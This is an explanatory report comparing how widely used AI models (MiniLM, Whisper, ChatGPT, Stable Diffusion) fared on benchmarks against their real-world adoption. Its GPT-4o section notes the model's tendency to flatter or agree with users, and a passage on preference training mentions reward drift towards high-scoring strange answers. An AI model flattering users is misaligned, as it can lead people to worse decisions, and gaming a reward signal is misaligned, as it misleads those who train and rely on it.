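Longpre and colleagues had better data, which counted each user's downloads of a model at most once a day. Models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate share of downloads. They attribute many of these downloads to outdated software that keeps loading models without really using them. They give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download an old model called OPT-125M.

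To remove this effect, they counted only downloads from a model's first year. BERT's common version still ranked second of all time, with 2.9 percent, but MiniLM dropped out of the top ten. This is weak evidence against MiniLM, because the filter excludes all later downloads, whether they come from a working search engine or a forgotten test. The study gives good reason to think raw counts exaggerate the use of old models, but it doesn't show by how much for MiniLM.

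Forgotten software also can't easily explain MiniLM's recent growth, because old programs running at a steady rate wouldn't increase downloads. Cloudsmith's *top 10 most popular llm models on hugging face* (2026) gives 142 million downloads for January 2026. The July figure was 80 percent higher. New projects may have adopted the model, or existing ones may be loading it more often. AI agents could account for part of the increase. They created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), though that figure doesn't cover downloads.

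Defaults in software libraries are probably a major reason these models are still downloaded so often. Sentence Transformers, which grew out of Reimers and Gurevych's work, accounted for 26.8 percent of downloads in Friedman's sample, and its introductory example loads MiniLM. BERTopic, a tool that groups documents by subject, uses MiniLM for English text unless the user picks another model. MiniLM was a strong choice for its size when it came out, and people who copy the example today get the same model without comparing it with anything newer.

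A company whose search runs on MiniLM depends on it, even if it uses the model only because it was the default. Some of this use is not included in Hugging Face's download count. For example, Chroma, a database for storing embeddings, also uses MiniLM by default but has supplied the model from its own storage.

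## Whisper: a widely used speech model that others beat on accuracy

Whisper is a family of open-weight models that turn recorded speech into text. OpenAI released it in 2022, and in late November 2026 its models still held the top two places in OpenRouter's *Transcription Model Rankings*. Whisper large-v3 Turbo had 17.2 million requests in a week and Whisper large-v3 had 10.8 million, just ahead of Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe 2 with 10.3 million. But in March 2026, at least 34 of the 86 systems on the main public leaderboard for speech recognition made fewer errors than Whisper large-v3.

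### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is word error rate (WER). A program lines the transcript up with a correct version and counts the words that are wrong, missing or extra:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number deleted, $I$ the number inserted, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "Please send the invoice to Anna before noon on Friday", and the transcript reads "Please send the invoice to Hannah before noon Friday morning". "Hannah" is a substitution, the missing "on" is a deletion, and "morning" is an insertion. That makes three errors in ten words, or 30 percent. All three count the same, although the invoice could go to the wrong person because of the wrong name, while the missing "on" does no harm.

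A literal count also treats "you're" as an error where the correct transcript has "you are". OpenAI wrote a program that converts both texts to one style before scoring, which cut the measured error rate by up to half on several test collections.

### Training on transcripts from the web

Before Whisper, researchers usually trained and tested a speech model on separate recordings from the same benchmark. The best-known of these benchmarks, LibriSpeech, consists of audiobooks. Its training and test clips share a reading style and transcription conventions, so a model can improve its score by learning patterns that don't help it transcribe a phone call.

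OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the web, when a typical academic collection had about 1,000 hours. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes the method. The supervision was "weak" because nobody had checked that the transcripts were right. About 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English translations.

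Many web transcripts come from older speech recognition programs, and a model trained on them would learn their mistakes. OpenAI filtered out transcripts with signs of machine transcription, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. It also removed most recordings whose language didn't match the transcript. After training a first model, the team inspected the large sources on which that model made the most errors and removed the bad ones.

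Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time. Software first measures the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. An encoder turns these measurements into a representation of the speech, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, using the sound and the words it has already written. If a sound could be "there" or "their", the earlier words help the decoder choose. Special tokens at the start set the language and the task, so the same model can transcribe speech or translate it into English.

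### Equal on audiobooks, far apart elsewhere

Whisper's best version had an error rate of 2.5 percent on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, while the best result at the time was 1.4 percent. To find out how well LibriSpeech scores predicted accuracy on other recordings, Radford and colleagues took a version of wav2vec 2.0 that matched Whisper on LibriSpeech and tested both models on 13 other sets. The wav2vec 2.0 model had learned from unlabelled audio before fine-tuning on LibriSpeech, but Whisper had not trained on any of the benchmarks' own training data.

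| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean (audiobooks) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech other (noisier audiobooks) | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| TED-LIUM (TED talks) | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| CORAAL (interviews in African American English) | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| AMI (meetings, distant microphone) | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of all 13 other sets | 29.3% | 12.8% |

Whisper made 55.2 percent fewer errors than the rival model on average across the 13 sets. Its advantage was small on the noisier audiobooks, which most resembled the rival's training data, and large on almost everything else. Even the smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters and a poor LibriSpeech error rate of 6.7 percent, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on other recordings.

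Noise had a similar effect. When the researchers mixed pub noise into LibriSpeech clips, many of the 14 rival models beat Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them did worse than Whisper once the speech was less than ten times as powerful as the noise.

Radford and colleagues argue that comparisons between people and machines on LibriSpeech had been misleading because the models had trained on thousands of LibriSpeech clips, practice that the people did not have. A model with a 1.4 percent error rate looked superhuman because an earlier study had measured a human error rate of 5.8 percent.

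OpenAI's text clean-up helped Whisper more than its rivals on three of the 13 sets, but Whisper's advantage was no larger on those three than on most of the others, so the clean-up can't explain the result. The researchers could not separate how much of the robustness came from the data and how much came from Whisper's decoder, which also works as a language model. The version of wav2vec 2.0 in this comparison had no language model.

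More training data did help. A medium-sized Whisper model trained on 3,405 hours had an average English error rate of 30.5 percent. The rate fell to 10.9 percent with 54,486 hours and to 9.9 percent with the full collection. The last increase in data helped more in other languages, where the error rate fell from 36.4 to 29.2 percent.

Whisper also did better than four commercial services on most of the longer recordings OpenAI tested. A developer in 2022 could therefore download a free model at least as good as many paid ones. Its middling LibriSpeech rank reflected this poorly because the test covered too narrow a range of speech.

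### Whisper's position in 2026

Hugging Face's Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard tests models on several kinds of recording, using methods described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Its main English ranking averaged error rates over eight sets of short clips, including meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. On 27 March 2026, Whisper large-v3, a version from 2023, averaged 7.44 percent. The leader, Transcribe from the Canadian company Cohere, averaged 5.42 percent, or about 20 fewer errors in every 1,000 words.

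Cohere released a successor, Transcribe 2, on 7 December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* that its average is 4.39 percent, the lowest of any open-weight model, though two commercial services do better. The original Transcribe now scores 6.26 percent, although the model hasn't changed, so the new scores can't be compared directly with those from March.

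One reason is probably that by July the leaderboard had stopped using TED talks, which are relatively easy to transcribe. According to a comparison on the website gmagazine, this alone raised Transcribe's average error rate to 5.84 percent. In March, Whisper made 37 percent more errors than Transcribe, and Transcribe 2 makes about 30 percent fewer than Transcribe. If those ratios hold on the same recordings, Whisper now makes about twice as many errors as Transcribe 2, the best open-weight model.

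Some of the newer models' lead may come from tuning them to the leaderboard's public tests, much as earlier models were fitted to LibriSpeech. The developer of one high-scoring model, MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B, disclosed that it had trained the model on the benchmarks' training data. In May 2026 the leaderboard's maintainers added recordings that developers can't access (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026), but left these recordings out of the default average.

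Models with similar average error can also differ in ways that matter to users. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3, a newer model from Nvidia, both had word error rates near 10 percent. But Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.31 percent of the values and Parakeet's 78.81 percent, a difference of about 126 values. Whisper may therefore be the better choice for a company that transcribes customers' account numbers.

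### Accuracy against speed

The leaderboard measures speed as the length of the audio divided by the time a model takes to transcribe it. A speed of 100 means that a minute of audio takes 0.6 seconds. These are the March 2026 results for short English clips:

| Model | Error | Speed | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | 14 |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B (Alibaba) | 5.76% | 148 | 52, including dialects |
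| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 3,330 | 25 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 146 | 99 |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 7.83% | 200 | 99 |
| FastConformer CTC Large (Nvidia) | 8.96% | 6,400 | 1 |

At these speeds, Whisper large-v3 needs about 25 seconds to transcribe an hour of audio, and Parakeet needs about one second. The most accurate models usually have decoders that write one token at a time, as Whisper's does, and each token takes another round of calculation. The fastest models save time by labeling all the slices of sound at once, but they make less use of the surrounding words and tend to make more errors.

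This trade-off doesn't explain Whisper's popularity, because Transcribe and Parakeet were both faster and more accurate in English. Srivastav and colleagues ran the models on a powerful data-centre processor, usually with up to 64 clips at once, so the speed gap could be different on a laptop.

Whisper compares better on other tasks. Its average error across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese was 4.81 percent, the same as Parakeet's and slightly below Qwen3 ASR 1.7B's 5.11 percent. Its error on long English recordings was 11.2 percent, compared with 9.73 percent for Transcribe and 7.32 percent for the best commercial service, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2.

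### Why people still choose Whisper

Downloads and derivative models also show that Whisper is heavily used. In early December 2026, Hugging Face counted 3 million recent downloads for Whisper large-v3 and 553,000 for Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3. About a third of the open models on the leaderboard in March used Whisper's encoder or its design. Some, such as Mistral's Voxtral Small, had lower error rates than the original.

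Ai2, an American research institute that has built a rival, attributes Whisper's wide use to its strong performance on real-world audio. The 2022 results support this explanation for its early success, but it is a weaker reason to choose Whisper today because newer models are also trained on huge and varied collections. Nvidia trained Parakeet on more than 670,000 hours of audio, almost as much as OpenAI used for the original Whisper.

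Whisper's robustness has limits too. Wetstone (2026), in *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids*, found that ready-made speech recognition struggles with children's voices. Whisper can also get stuck repeating a phrase or produce text unrelated to the recording. Users have partly fixed this with WhisperX, a community program that finds the stretches containing speech and passes only those to Whisper. Brown University's transcription service uses WhisperX, and the university's *Comparing speech to text models* reports that this greatly reduces invented text.

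Language coverage is a stronger reason. An app with users around the world can run Whisper for all of them, while Transcribe covers 14 languages and needs to know in advance which one it is transcribing. But coverage doesn't guarantee quality. For the original Whisper, Radford and colleagues found that a language's error rate halved with every 16-fold increase in its training audio:

$$\text{WER} \propto \text{hours}^{-1/4}$$

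Most languages had less than 1,000 hours of training audio, and Whisper's results for many were poor. Meta's Omnilingual ASR covers more than 1,600 languages, but its largest version was less than half as fast as Whisper large-v3 in March and made more errors in English.

Whisper's MIT licence lets companies use and modify it commercially with few conditions. This probably encouraged developers to build versions such as faster-whisper, which runs more quickly, and whisper.cpp, which runs on ordinary computers. Cohere and Alibaba now use a permissive licence too, so Whisper's is less of an advantage. Parakeet's licence requires users to credit Nvidia, which can be awkward for a company selling a product under its own name. Whisper's community software may matter more than its licence. The comparison on gmagazine found nothing equivalent for the newer models, although Transcribe already had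 versions for Apple computers and web browsers by July.

Being early helped Whisper become a standard, and people may now use it by default because existing software includes it, as with MiniLM. Even the Open ASR Leaderboard defines a short recording as one under 30 seconds because Whisper can process at most 30 seconds of audio at once. The leaderboard's method for cleaning up text also closely follows OpenAI's.

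Whisper also has a price advantage on OpenRouter. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *Best Speech-to-Text and Transcription Models* listed Whisper large-v3 Turbo at $0.000003 per second, or about one cent per hour of audio. MAI-Transcribe 2 cost ten cents per hour and Scribe v2 about 22 cents. Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* page lists Turbo at about three cents per hour.

But a low price can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3 ASR 1.7B cost the same as Whisper large-v3 on OpenRouter, ran at almost the same speed in the March tests and made fewer errors in English. Customers could switch by changing little more than the model's name, because all transcription models there share one interface. Even so, Whisper large-v3 produced 1.91 billion characters of text in a week and the Qwen model 212 million, about a ninth as much. The most likely remaining reasons are Whisper's wider language coverage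 and familiarity, though OpenRouter's figures don't measure how much each contributes.

Whisper's lead may not last. Requests for Turbo fell 16 percent in the latest week, while requests for OpenAI's closed model GPT Transcribe more than quadrupled, to 3.95 million. Such jumps may come from a few large customers, and the ranking is too new to show a long trend. OpenRouter did not yet publish usage figures for Whisper in May 2026.

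## ChatGPT: a product whose first model did not lead the tests

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 as files for developers to download. On 30 November that year, it launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that needed only a web browser. Within two months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Three Google models scored higher than ChatGPT's model family on the best-known test of general knowledge, but Google had not opened any of them to the public.

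### Scores in November 2022

The test, MMLU, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing would get about 25 percent, and the average person who took the test scored 34.5 percent. That human average and most of the scores below come from *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), a Google paper. The GPT-3.5 and Flan-PaLM scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The highest score comes from *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022), which Google published the day before ChatGPT came out.

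| Model | Developer | MMLU score | Open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 43.9% | yes |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 60.0% | no |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 67.6% | no |
| PaLM | Google | 69.3% | no |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 70.0% | yes |
| U-PaLM | Google | 70.7% | no |
| Flan-PaLM | Google | 75.2% | no |
| Flan-U-PaLM | Google | 75.4% | no |

The 70.0 percent is for the GPT-3.5 series, and ChatGPT's launch version may have scored slightly differently.

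Part of the gap comes from how the developers ran the test. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 five solved questions before each new one. Google did the same for U-PaLM, and the two models' scores differed by only 0.7 points. Google gave Flan-U-PaLM more help by having it write out its reasoning before answering (a method called chain of thought), repeat this several times per question, and give the most common answer.

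Such choices can move a score by several points. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports that Flan-PaLM scored 83.8 percent on MMLU's professional medicine questions with direct answers and 76.5 percent with chain of thought. On medical genetics, chain of thought raised its score from 70 to 75 percent. *UL2* (2022) reports that Flan-PaLM scored 73.5 percent with direct answers across all subjects, on a separate set of development questions. Flan-PaLM was therefore probably still ahead of GPT-3.5 with direct answers, but by three or four points instead of five.

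OpenAI compared GPT-3.5 with the best outside language model on seven benchmarks. GPT-3.5 was behind on four, level on one and ahead on two. The biggest difference was on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, where GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 percent of the tasks and PaLM solved 26.2 percent.

### Why Google held its chatbot back

Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but offered it only in a test environment. Its sister company DeepMind had decided not to release the chatbot Sparrow, citing security reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

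At a staff meeting in December 2022, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI division, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, Entrepreneur reported. Gizmodo gives a similar account. The explanation is plausible because people relied on Google for correct information, and a chatbot that invented facts could have damaged that trust.

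Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) was blunter in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford University, saying that Google had "messed up" by investing too little in AI. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things".

### How training on human preferences works

A model such as GPT-3 learns to continue text, and a likely continuation of an instruction is sometimes another instruction. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and it replied with more requests for stories. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that they had retrained at OpenAI, wrote the story. They picked the example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often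 GPT-3 failed in this way.

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers. They first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. This training set had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labellers.

Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to a prompt, and each ranking gave OpenAI between 6 and 36 pairs to compare. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward $r$. The difference between two answers' rewards predicts which one a labeller will prefer, by the same formula as Arena's ratings but on a different scale. If the labeller chose the answer with the lower reward, training raises that reward and lowers the other.

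Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted GPT-3's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. One danger is that the model drifts towards strange answers that happen to get high scores. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the first fine-tuned version:

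$$\text{adjusted reward} = r - \beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability the model now gives an answer, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the first fine-tuned version gave it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2 but has become ten times as likely as before. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 and the adjusted reward is 1.77. An answer with a reward of 1.9 and an unchanged probability would rank higher.

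The first fine-tuning and the final step together took less than 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, though this comparison leaves out the labellers' pay.

### What people preferred and what the benchmarks measured

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labellers judged the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

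Evaluators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. GPT-3 did better when the researchers put an introduction with examples before each prompt, but InstructGPT still won 71 percent of the comparisons. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best introduction. Few ordinary users would do that, so part of InstructGPT's advantage was that it worked without such preparation.

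The retraining also made some benchmark scores worse. InstructGPT's first version scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step of the retraining reduced these losses. InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on the other three.

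Google had also fine-tuned models to follow instructions, mostly on tasks from public benchmarks. Wei and Tay point out that this training made the models easier to use as well as better at tests. Ouyang and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN, an earlier and smaller collection of such tasks from Google. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to this model 78 percent of the time.

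The researchers' main explanation is that the public tasks didn't resemble customers' work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can score, such as sorting texts into categories or answering questions with one right answer. These made up only about 18 percent of what customers asked for, while about 57 percent was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

OpenAI designed the experiment, wrote the labellers' instructions and took the prompts from its own customers, all of which could favour its model. Labellers who had not helped with the training preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had helped, so the model had not just learned one group's tastes. But nearly all the prompts were in English, and two labellers agreed only about 73 percent of the time. The study also didn't include Flan-PaLM, which was much larger than GPT-3 and was trained on many more tasks.

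OpenAI later found that training on preferences made almost no difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. If the same was true of GPT-3.5, a test like MMLU would not have measured most of the improvement that made ChatGPT pleasant to use.

Preferences and test scores can also agree. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, far above GPT-3.5, and labellers who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 percent of 5,214 prompts.

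### The launch

ChatGPT started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) used the InstructGPT method again, but added conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. As a result, ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and was better at spotting false assumptions. When OpenAI asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506.

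OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and asked users for feedback. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, wrote too much, and could change its answer when a user rephrased the question.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million users within five days of ChatGPT's launch. The bank UBS estimated that it had 57 million by the end of December, according to ITIF (2023), an American think tank. UBS's estimate for January was 100 million monthly users, according to the Reuters report *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years.

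UBS based its estimate on web traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which found about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than twice as many as in December. Traffic data can count one person with two devices twice, so the 100 million figure is less certain than a company's own count. Even if it were off by a third, ChatGPT would still have grown much faster than TikTok.

### Galactica, released two weeks earlier

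Meta put its scientific language model Galactica online in the same month and withdrew it within days. Galactica had good test results. It scored 20.4 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while PaLM scored 8.8 percent with more than four times as many parameters. On recalling scientific equations, it scored 68.2 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for the latest GPT-3 at the time, according to *Galactica* (2022).

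Galactica and ChatGPT could both state falsehoods confidently. Meta presented Galactica as a tool for organizing scientific knowledge, where invented facts are especially harmful. ChatGPT's users could ask for a poem or a draft email, where a factual error often matters less. This probably helped ChatGPT survive its early mistakes, but the two companies also differed in how much criticism they would accept. Meta took Galactica down before anyone could learn whether people would use it regularly.

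### Separating the causes

Google's models had no public users in 2022, whatever their scores, because Google chose not to release them. But availability did not guarantee a large audience. Developers could already use GPT-3 and early versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's paid service, and neither became a mass product.

OpenAI released a model called davinci-003 alongside ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that it belonged to the same GPT-3.5 series and that OpenAI had also trained it on human preferences. But davinci-003 was for developers, who paid for each use, and only ChatGPT drew a huge audience. Since the models were so similar, most of the difference in popularity must come from how OpenAI offered them. ChatGPT had a simple chat window, was free and had extra training on conversations. OpenAI introduced all three together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

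Training on human preferences was probably necessary too. A free chat window connected to the original GPT-3 would often have responded to a request by writing more requests like it, and many visitors would have given up. The InstructGPT experiment supports this, although it measured which answers people preferred, not whether they came back.

Timing is harder to assess because only one chatbot could be the first to become popular. According to Hu, analysts expected ChatGPT's rapid spread to give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, and its growing use was already providing feedback that helped train it. If Google had opened LaMDA a month earlier, it might have gained the same advantage, or had the same experience as Meta.

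### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. OpenAI said that GPT-5 outperformed its earlier models on benchmarks, made fewer factual errors, and was less inclined to flatter users or agree with them. The replaced models included GPT-4o, which many people liked for its warm manner.

Users protested so strongly when OpenAI removed GPT-4o that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, ITPro reported.

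On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to the new models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI had since given its newer models more personality and let users choose a tone such as "Friendly". Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

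People protested online again under the hashtag #keep4o. Some described the model as an accessibility aid for people with disabilities or chronic illness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, but business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their customized chatbots until 3 April, and developers could still use it through OpenAI's paid service.

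The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) confirms that only subscribers had regained access to it, while OpenAI's percentage appears to cover all users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. Subscribers also had to select GPT-4o themselves, because ChatGPT used a newer model by default. The figure is also from January, when some of GPT-4o's admirers may already have moved to newer models with a similar tone.

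Even so, a figure this low makes it unlikely that most users would have gone back to GPT-4o if they could. The protest shows that some people were strongly attached to a model with lower scores, and that benchmarks had not measured what they valued in it. The protest doesn't show how many people felt this way in August 2025, or how many cancelled their subscriptions. Their preference also doesn't prove that GPT-4o served them better, since people can enjoy flattery that leads them to worse decisions.

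The episode also shows that most people rarely choose a model. When OpenAI changed the default, nearly all of ChatGPT's users moved to the new model without doing anything. Even conversations begun with GPT-4o continued with its successors, as OpenAI explained to customers. Someone who moved to a rival chatbot would have had to start again or copy their conversations across, which is a reason to stay with ChatGPT even when another company's model scores higher.

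### User numbers in late 2026

In July 2026 ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a number OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). Growth then sped up, and on 2 November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, put the number at 1.2 billion, 200 million more than 60 days earlier (DoNews, *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*).

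Claude Opus 5.5, a rival's model, ranked first on the Intelligence Index six days before Fry spoke. Brand and habit probably help explain why ChatGPT still had so many users. Fry also reported that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only questions for which it searched the web. People who ask ChatGPT everyday questions like these have little reason to check a leaderboard first.

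ChatGPT's lead has nevertheless narrowed. Its market share fell below 50 percent for the first time in June 2026 as Google's Gemini gained users, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users at the time, so the smaller share didn't mean its audience was small or shrinking. In early December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still put ChatGPT first, with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude growing quickly and xAI's Grok largely stalled.

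The exact gaps are uncertain because the available figures for the chatbots don't all measure the same thing. Suppose 100 people open a chatbot every week and another 100 open it once a month. The chatbot has 200 monthly users but only about 125 in a typical week, so a rival with the same audience would look 60 percent bigger if it published its monthly figure and the first chatbot published its weekly one.

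## Stable Diffusion: an image model that anyone could download and retrain

Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. The London company Stability AI released it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and people could run it on a home graphics card. Earlier that year, Google had announced Imagen and Parti, two image models with better test scores, but did not release either to the public. Stable Diffusion's users could also retrain it, and much of its influence came from what they added.

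### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes random noise into a real picture, and a neural network predicts what the noise was. For each number $x$ in the picture, the noisy value is:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \alpha x + \sigma \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. Suppose a pixel's value is 0.5, the noise is −1, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.6. The noisy value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network predicts noise of −0.9, its error is 0.1, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squares of such errors. The prediction also gives an estimate of the original pixel: (−0.2 + 0.54)/0.8 = 0.425.

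To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which steer every prediction. The network predicts the noise both with the prompt and without it, and the program then exaggerates the difference:

$$\epsilon_{\text{final}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

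The number $w$ is the guidance scale. If the two predictions are 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, a scale of 3 gives 0.9. Stronger guidance makes pictures match the prompt better but reduces their variety. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) also found that stronger guidance can produce unnaturally bright colours, in the Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*.

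### Working on a compressed picture

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and early diffusion models processed all of them at each step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that the most powerful models would have taken 150 to 1,000 days to train on a single data-centre processor.

They solved this by compressing the picture first. They trained an encoder to shrink pictures and a decoder to rebuild them, then ran the diffusion process on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, the compressed version is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point. That makes 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the original picture. Once the grid is free of noise, the decoder turns it into a full picture in a single pass.

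This works because most of the data in a picture describes fine detail that people hardly notice. In a test on filling in missing parts of photographs, Rombach and colleagues found that models working on compressed images were at least 2.7 times as fast as models with the same number of parameters working on full-size pixels, and gave better results. But too much compression lost visible detail, so a grid 32 times smaller in each direction limited the quality.

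Stable Diffusion was also small. Its main network had 860 million parameters, according to *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), Stability AI's paper on a later version. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.7 GB, which leaves room on an ordinary gaming graphics card for the text encoder, the decoder and the calculations. Parti's 20 billion parameters would take up 40 GB, so few people could have run it at home even if Google had released it.

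### Scores on FID

Researchers usually compared image models by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. FID measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. A program feeds both sets through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and records a long list of numbers, called features, for each picture. It then compares the averages and the spread of these features. For a single feature, the formula is:

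$$\text{FID} = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the averages for the real and generated pictures, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations. A lower FID is better. Suppose the real pictures have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Generated pictures with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 get an FID of 1 + 1 = 2. A model that made the same picture every time would have a standard deviation of zero, so its FID would be 4 even if its average were right. The full formula also accounts for how the features vary together.

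The standard test used 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. None of the four models below had trained specifically on COCO. The Parti score comes from *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) and the DALL-E 2 score from *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022).

| Model | Developer | FID | Who could use it in mid-2022 |
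|---|---|---|---|
| Parti | Google | 7.23 | Google only |
| Imagen | Google | 7.27 | Google only |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | 10.39 | people with access to OpenAI's preview |
| Latent diffusion | Rombach and colleagues | 12.63 | anyone who downloaded it |

The last model is Stable Diffusion's predecessor. It had a different text encoder and 1.45 billion parameters, so its score is only a rough guide to how the released Stable Diffusion would score. The tiny gap between Parti's and Imagen's scores means little, because Google generated 16 pictures per caption with Parti and used another model to pick the best one, but made no such selection for Imagen.

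Human raters also preferred Imagen to both DALL-E 2 and the latent diffusion model that preceded Stable Diffusion when Saharia and colleagues showed them pictures for 200 difficult prompts. They judged Imagen's pictures more realistic and closer to the prompts. Google ran this comparison on its own model, but the differences were large. The latent diffusion model was probably worse than Imagen by any reasonable measure.

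### What FID misses

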